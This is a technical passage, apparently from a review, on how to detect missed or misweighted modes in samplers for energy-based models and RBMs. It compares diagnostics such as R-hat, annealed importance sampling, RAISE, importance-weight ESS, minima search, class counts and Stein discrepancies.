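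Samples from persistent chains can mislead because they depend on the chains' history as well as on the current model. Decelle and colleagues observe that many papers show only these samples, or samples from short runs that start at the data. In the earlier mixture of two Gaussians, plotting the persistent chains would have shown many samples from both modes long after the model had almost lost one. Grathwohl and colleagues found the same problem in their test with exact sampling. Starting new chains from random states is a more demanding test, which Decelle and colleagues' CD-10 model failed.

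### A target that changes at every update

R-hat and ESS assume that all draws come from chains with the same target. A persistent chain recorded over many updates violates this assumption, which can make mixing look worse or better than it is. If the model shifts during the recording, the first and second halves of each chain differ and split R-hat rises, even if the sampler follows the model perfectly. But the updates also push chains out of modes they occupy too often, so the recorded chains may move between modes and have a short autocorrelation time, even though they would stay trapped if the parameters stopped changing.

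Using only the draws within one update avoids this problem, but 10 or 100 steps are usually too few. In an example from epidemiology, Margossian and Gelman ran four chains that were nearly stationary after warm-up. With 4,000 draws in total, R̂ was 1.00 in all five repetitions. With 40 draws, it ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

A proper check therefore requires freezing the parameters and running separate chains. Suppose the relaxation time is 1,000 steps, so that τ_int is about 2,000. Reaching a total ESS of 400, the minimum that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, then takes about 800,000 steps plus warm-up. A PCD-10 run with 500 chains uses that many steps in 160 updates, so occasional checks are practical, but their results can soon be out of date. In Béreux and colleagues' experiment with two clusters, ordinary chains went from crossing freely to crossing rarely within about five updates.

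### Chains from data and chains from random states

Decelle and colleagues compute a merging time by comparing chains started at real images with chains started at random states. Because one set starts at the data, the comparison does not depend on the random-start chains finding the modes that contain data. If the random-start chains enter a spurious mode while the data-start chains stay near the data, the two sets disagree. For CD-10 models late in training, the two sets never reached the same sample quality. The comparison reveals a failure that reconstruction error would miss, but it does not measure how much probability each region holds.

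Agreement between the two sets of chains is stronger evidence than a low R̂ from random starts alone. It still depends on which summary is compared, since two sets of images can have the same amount of fine detail but different contents. The comparison also can't reveal a spurious mode that neither set of chains reaches. Koshka and Novotny's long classical search missed some minima, which suggests that this can happen in trained RBMs.

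Suppose 0.1% of random starts fall into a spurious mode, chains outside it take 10 million steps on average to enter, and chains inside it take 100 million to leave. By detailed balance, the mode holds about 91% of the probability. If 1,000 chains start at random states and 1,000 at data, and all run for 1,000 steps, there is about a 30% chance that none of them enters the mode.

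## Diagnostics that use information from outside the chains

If no chain enters a mode, the chains' output contains no evidence that the mode exists. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as energy evaluations at points the chains never visited, an independent estimate of Z, or a problem with known mode proportions.

### Annealed importance sampling

Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, turned simulated annealing into a method for estimating Z. Annealing alone does not end in each mode with the right probability, so Neal gives each run a weight w that corrects for this. Let p₀ be a simple distribution, such as the uniform one, and let

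f_β(x) = p₀(x)^(1−β) · exp(−βE(x))

1. Draw a state x from p₀ and set w = 1.
2. Raise β slightly and multiply w by f_new(x)/f_old(x).
3. Move x by one or more MCMC steps for the new distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average of w over many independent runs is an unbiased estimate of Z, however few values of β are used. Carbone and colleagues weight persistent chains in the same way, but with parameter updates in place of changes in β. The weighted average Σ w f(x) / Σ w estimates the average of any function f under the model, so it gives a second estimate of the negative phase to compare with the one from the training chains.

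An unbiased estimate of Z can still be too low most of the time. Suppose a mode holds a share s of the probability and a run ends there with probability a. The runs that end there must then have an average weight of sZ/a. If s is 90% and a is 0.0001, this is 9,000Z. About 90% of the time, none of 1,000 runs ends in the mode and the estimate is 0.1Z, which overstates the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats per image. The rest of the time, usually one run ends there and the estimate is about 9Z, which brings the average over many sets of runs up to Z.

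Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing*, point out that large overestimates of ln Z are rare. The probability of overestimating it by more than b is less than e^(−b). No similar limit applies to underestimates, so if two annealing schedules disagree strongly, the higher estimate of Z is usually the better one.

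In one of their tests, the estimated log-likelihood of an RBM with 500 hidden units was −106.5 when annealing started from the uniform distribution and −124.1 when it started from independent pixels with the data's average brightness. The first estimate was therefore probably about 18 nats too high, although it had appeared to level off as they added more values of β.

### Annealing in reverse

With an exact sample from the model, one can run the same procedure backwards, lowering β from 1 to 0. The average of 1/w then estimates 1/Z, and the resulting estimate of ln Z tends to be too high. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) combines the two directions to bracket the true value. It applies the method to simulated data, for which an exact sample is available because one draws the unknown quantities first and then generates the data from them.

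No such shortcut is available for a trained energy-based model, and *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) states the upper bound only for exact samples. If reverse runs start from the samples of trapped chains, both directions can give the same wrong estimate. Suppose the chains sample correctly from modes that hold a share ω of the probability, and a forward run ends in those modes with probability φ. Reverse runs that start from the chains' samples then give an estimate of ωZ/φ. If forward runs almost never reach the missed modes either, φ is close to 1 and both directions give about ωZ. In the numerical example, both would give about 0.1Z, whereas reverse runs that start in the missed mode would give 9,000Z and reveal the problem.

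Burda and colleagues avoid needing an exact sample by starting the reverse runs at a test image. Their method, RAISE, estimates the probability that forward annealing runs would produce that image. It usually underestimates the log-likelihood, whereas forward annealing usually overestimates it. They tested both on RBMs trained on handwritten digits, using 100,000 intermediate distributions.

| Training method, hidden units | Exact | Forward, uniform start | RAISE, uniform start | Forward, data-based start | RAISE, data-based start |
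|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1, 20 | −164.5 | −164.5 | −165.3 | −164.5 | −164.1 |
| PCD, 20 | −150.1 | −150.0 | −150.6 | −150.1 | −150.2 |
| CD-1, 500 | Unknown | −106.5 | −150.8 | −124.1 | −124.8 |
| PCD, 500 | Unknown | −100.0 | −101.1 | −101.3 | −101.3 |
| CD-25, 500 | Unknown | −86.4 | −88.5 | −86.4 | −86.4 |

With a uniform start, the two methods' estimates in the third row differ by 44 nats, a clear sign that at least one is wrong. *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* (2022) uses the same pair of estimates to check its own RBMs.

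Close agreement does not rule out a spurious mode, however. If a spurious mode holds a share 1 − ω of the probability and forward runs never enter it, the runs produce a real image with probability p(x)/ω instead of p(x). RAISE then overstates the log-likelihood by −ln ω, the same error as in forward annealing. The first row shows a mild version of this problem. By exact calculation, the RBM gave 93% of its probability to a single hidden state, but the annealing runs produced more varied images than the model would, and RAISE came out 0.4 nats too high.

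### Effective sample size of importance weights

Some samplers, such as normalizing flows, have a computable density q(x). Each of their samples has an importance weight exp(−E(x))/q(x), and the effective sample size (ESS) measures how even these weights are. If q matches the model perfectly on modes that hold a share ω of the probability and misses the rest, every weight equals ωZ, so the ESS is at its maximum however small ω is.

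Xu tested this on a mixture of eight Gaussians in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced a single component missed 87% of the mass, yet its ESS was 98–99.6% of the sample size. Trained flows that covered two components missed 78–87% of the mass, with an ESS of 91–97%. Xu also proves that if ln q is within δ of the correct value everywhere on the covered modes, the ESS is at least e^(−4δ) of the sample size. For δ = 0.05, the ESS is therefore at least 82%, however much mass is missing.

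Weight misallocation does reduce the ESS, because the weights then differ between modes. If q is correct within each mode but gives mode j a share qⱼ instead of pⱼ, the ESS as a fraction of the sample size is

1 / Σⱼ (pⱼ²/qⱼ)

If two modes hold 30% and 70% of the mass and the sampler splits its samples evenly between them, the ESS is 86%, so it stays high even when the misallocation is moderate. In Xu's tests, misallocating 8% of the mass left an ESS of 96%, and misallocating 64% reduced it to 14%.

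Comparing the sampler's own estimate of Z with an independent one has the opposite weakness, since it detects missing modes but not mass misallocated among the modes the sampler reaches. Xu built three samplers that each dropped modes holding 10.4% of the mass and misallocated 0%, 1% or 6% among the others. The gap between the two estimates of Z was 10.4% for all three. For twelve samplers that reached every mode, comparison with an annealed reference estimate showed no missing mass, although up to 64% was misallocated.

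Neither check applies directly to a Markov chain stopped after k steps, whose density is usually impractical to compute.

### Searching the energy for missed minima

Xu's alternative looks for modes in the energy itself and needs neither the sampler's density nor Z.

1. Run an optimiser from many random starting points, and refine the results with second derivatives to find local minima.
2. Estimate each minimum's mass from its depth and curvature, using the Gaussian formula given earlier, and normalise the masses to get shares pⱼ.
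3. Assign each of the sampler's draws to the nearest minimum, with distances scaled by the local curvature, to get shares qⱼ.
4. Add up the shortfalls (pⱼ − qⱼ)₊.

This estimate of the missing mass includes both support loss and misallocation. Xu compared it with the best of several annealed estimates on three 16-dimensional targets. "Many-Well" has 32 non-Gaussian modes, and the rotated version also stretches the space unevenly. The table gives each estimate's computation, as a percentage of the computation used to train the sampler, and its average error in the missing mass.

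| Target | Search: computation | Search: error | Annealed estimate: computation | Annealed estimate: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 2.7% | 0.018 | 71% | 0.015 |
| Gaussian mixture, longer search | 10.4% | 0.0001 | 71% | 0.015 |
| Many-Well | 2.7% | 0.0014 | 282% | 0.008 |
| Rotated Many-Well | 2.7% | 0.0008 | 282% | 0.111 |

The Gaussian formula works for Many-Well because an error that multiplies every mode's mass by the same factor cancels out. If each factor is within a fraction η of a common value, the error in the missing mass is at most 2η/(1 − η). Counting how often parallel tempering visited each mode also gave the right answer on Many-Well, but took about 16 times as much computation as the search.

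Xu also trained two versions of a sampler whose density can't be computed, which differed only in how they limited large gradients. One reached a single mode of Many-Well and missed 57% of the mass, while the other reached all 32 modes but misallocated 56% of the mass. The search measured both fractions to within 0.006.

### Incomplete searches

The estimate is reliable only if the search finds the important modes. If the search and the sampler both miss the same one of two equal modes, the estimated missing mass is zero when half the mass is missing. An incomplete search can also overestimate the missing mass.

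To catch such cases, Xu checks whether the search has stopped finding new modes. The total mass and the number of modes must each grow by less than 10% when the number of starts quadruples, and modes found from only one start must hold less than 5% of the mass. In 60 test runs, 16 passed, and 15 of those had an error below about 0.01. But both the smaller and the larger search can miss a mode with a tiny basin of attraction, just as random-start chains can all miss it. Xu therefore distrusts results that fail the check but doesn't treat passing as proof that no modes are missing.

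The method failed on a physical model of 13 attracting atoms, which has about 1,500 local minima. Moving or rotating the whole cluster does not change its energy, so six of the curvatures are zero and the Gaussian formula works only after one removes those directions. More seriously, wide minima can hold most of the mass at high temperatures yet be hard for an optimiser to find. With 500 starts, the search captured only 3–4% of the mass found with 6,000 starts. The search worked well at low temperatures, but a single minimum then held nearly all the probability. Xu found no temperature at which the cluster had several important modes and the search was also reliable.

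### The search during training

All of these tests used samplers trained on a fixed energy, but in likelihood training the energy changes at every update. A few optimiser steps could track the known minima, but finding new ones would require fresh searches, so the check would take much more computation over a whole run than the 2.7% in the table suggests.

Training also uses few chains. With 100 chains and ten equally heavy modes, even perfect sampling gives an average estimated shortfall of about 12%, because some modes receive too few chains by chance. As with R-hat, a useful check would need frozen parameters and more samples.

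The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, and Xu estimates that it would equal the computation used to train the sampler at about 700 dimensions. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions. The mass formula does not apply to binary RBMs, because their energy has no second derivatives with respect to the binary states. Cooling samples can still list an RBM's minima, but another method would have to estimate the masses.

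Where the search is practical, it could reveal more about a model in training than about a fixed target, because each mode's mass can be compared with its share of the data, which tests the model, as well as with its share of the chains, which tests the sampler. A mode with large mass but no data is spurious.

### The impossibility of a certificate

Xu proves that no method can certify full coverage from finitely many finite-precision evaluations of exp(−E) and its first two derivatives. The proof adds a Gaussian bump to exp(−E), far enough from every evaluated point that the computed values do not change. The method therefore follows the same steps and returns the same answer, even though the bump can hold nearly all of the probability.

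The required distance can be small. Suppose exp(−E) initially integrates to 1 in 16 dimensions and the method reads its values to a precision of 10⁻¹⁰. By Xu's formula, an added bump containing 99% of the new total can go undetected about 7.2 units from every evaluated point. After a million evaluations, any ball of radius 18 still has room for such a bump. Exact values would not help, because the bump could be exactly zero outside a small ball.

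The theorem treats the energy as a black box, but knowing the energy's structure can rule out hidden modes. For example, Tosh's condition on the weights rules them out by guaranteeing that the chains mix quickly. If the model is small enough, one can also sum over all its states.

### Tests with known answers

*Improving the Evaluation of Samplers on Multi-Modal Targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) proposes testing samplers on a mixture of two Gaussians with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The components are wide in different directions, and the experimenter can vary the distance between them and the number of dimensions. Because the correct weights are known, counting the samples in each mode is enough to measure the error.

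Each test was repeated 48 times with 8,192 samples. Langevin chains with an acceptance test became trapped as soon as the separation or dimension created a significant barrier. Their estimates had zero variance because every run gave the same wrong answer. Normalizing flows trained only on the energy recovered both modes in the easiest cases and otherwise collapsed to one. Sequential Monte Carlo, which adds resampling to annealing, did much better, but deteriorated when both the separation and the dimension were large. Parallel tempering deteriorated more slowly but used about 20 times the computation. A diffusion-based method did best in high dimensions.

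These results are close to a best case, since Grenioux and colleagues tuned every sampler using exact samples from the target. A sampler that succeeds on such a target may still fail on a trained energy with many modes of different shapes. Failure is more informative, because a sampler that gets the relative weights of two known Gaussians wrong is unlikely to do better on a harder problem.

*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests its sampler on harder mixtures with 40, 80 and 120 modes in the plane. The total variation distance between the sampler's output and the target, measured on binned samples, rose from 0.19 with 40 modes to 0.30 with 120. The paper also tests the sampler on clusters of up to 55 particles, but the reference samples for these come from long MCMC runs. If those runs missed a mode,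 a sampler that found it would receive a worse score.

When a model is small enough to enumerate, one can test on a trained energy instead of an artificial one. An RBM with 20 hidden units has only about a million hidden states, so one can compute the exact probability of each. One can also draw exact samples by choosing a hidden state according to these probabilities and then drawing the visible units given that state. Burda and colleagues used enumeration to establish that the CD-1 model put 93% of its probability on one hidden state. This would have been hard to detect from the likelihood alone, because if the other 7% had fitted the data perfectly, the loss in log-likelihood would have been at most 2.7 nats.

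### Class counts

When the data have labels, a classifier can be used to count how many samples belong to each class. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error for a class with a 10% share is about 1 percentage point. Carbone and colleagues measured the proportions of their three digits this way.

*Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses class counts to test whether chains move between modes in an energy-based model of binary digit images. All 100 chains started at the same image of a 7 and ran for 10,000 steps. With an ordinary gradient-guided sampler, the chains stayed mostly near the starting digit, and the divergence between the class counts and equal proportions was 4.16. A modified sampler that discourages returns to heavily visited regions reduced the divergence to 0.68.

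This is good evidence that the ordinary chains were trapped, but not that the modified ones sampled the model correctly. The model may not give the ten digits equal probability, and the modified sampler used an approximation for which the convergence proof does not hold. On a model of CIFAR-10 photographs, Hu and colleagues' ten chains reached seven of the ten classes with the modified sampler and five with the ordinary one. These counts are weak evidence, because ten perfect, independent samples from equally likely classes would cover 6.5 classes on average, and five or fewer about 15% of the time.

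Class counts generally measure the energy's own class proportions only if the chains have run long enough to reach them. Samples from shorter runs can match the data's classes even if the energy's proportions are wrong, as in Decelle and colleagues' model with too many 1s. Counts also cannot reveal missed modes within a class, and a classifier without a "none of these" option will label even a spurious image as some digit.

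The probabilities of individual images cannot replace these counts. In one of Burda and colleagues' RBMs, the average log-likelihood of a 1 was 56.6 nats higher than that of an 8. The model could still produce 8s, because 8s vary more than 1s and so have many more plausible images.

### Stein discrepancies

A Stein discrepancy tests samples using only the slope of the model's log-density, so it needs no Z. It relies on an identity that holds for any smooth vector function g that does not grow too fast:

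⟨g(x)·∇ ln p(x) + div g(x)⟩_p = 0

Here div g is the sum of the derivatives of each component of g along its own coordinate. The identity holds because multiplying the expression by p gives the divergence of p·g, which integrates to zero. For samples from another distribution q, the average is instead ⟨g·(∇ ln p − ∇ ln q)⟩_q. The discrepancy is the largest value of this average over a chosen set of functions g. Kernel versions use a set for which the maximum has a formula, while Grathwohl and colleagues train a neural network to find g.

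They penalise the average square of g, which makes the best g proportional to the difference between the two slopes. The discrepancy is then proportional to the average squared difference, the quantity that score matching minimises, so it is just as insensitive to the weights of separated modes. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) suggests a workaround for score matching, which is to fit a separate model to each cluster of the data and weight each model by the number of data points in its cluster.

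The discrepancy can also miss support loss. Suppose the target is two equally weighted Gaussians of width 1 with centres 10 apart, and every sample comes from the first. Half the average squared slope difference is then only about 10⁻⁵, although half of the probability is missing. This is because the slopes differ mainly near and beyond the midpoint, and only about one sample in 3.5 million lies beyond it.

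*Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) uses a mixture of two separated Gaussians with the wrong weights as a cautionary example for kernel Stein discrepancy, even though the paper's theory covers such targets. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that matching second derivatives has the same weakness as matching first derivatives. In *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022), a version for discrete data barely changed with the mixture weight when two Poisson distributions were far apart.

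Adding noise can join the modes and make the slopes depend on the weights again. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) reviews recent results in which a suitable range of noise levels preserves information about the weights. For an explicit energy, however, the slope of the noise-smoothed model is an average over states, and estimating that average runs into the same sampling problem.

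### Comparison of the diagnostics

The table assumes well-separated modes and parameters that stay fixed during the check.

| Diagnostic | Support loss | Weight misallocation | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-hat and chain-based ESS | Only if some chains reach the missed mode | Can show disagreement between chains, but not the correct shares | Several long chains |
| Reconstruction error, pseudo-likelihood | No | No | Data |
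| Chains from data and from random states | Only if one set reaches the missed mode | Only if chains cross between modes | Long runs from both starts |
| Importance-weight ESS | No | Yes, but weakly if mild | A sampler with a computable density |
| Comparison of Z estimates | Yes, if the reference includes the missed modes | No | A computable density and a reliable reference |
| Weighted averages from annealing | Yes, if annealing runs reach the missed modes | Yes, if the weights are not too uneven | Many annealing runs |
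| Forward and reverse annealing | Yes, for the annealing runs themselves | No | Exact samples from the model for a guaranteed bracket |
| Search for minima with local masses | Yes, if the search finds the missed modes | Yes, if it finds the important modes | Second derivatives and moderate dimension |
| Targets with known mode weights | Yes, on the test target | Yes, on the test target | A test target that resembles the real problem |
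| Enumeration | Yes | Yes | A very small model |
| Class counts | Only for whole classes | Only between classes | A classifier and known correct proportions |
| Stein discrepancy | Very weakly | Very weakly | The slope of the log-density |
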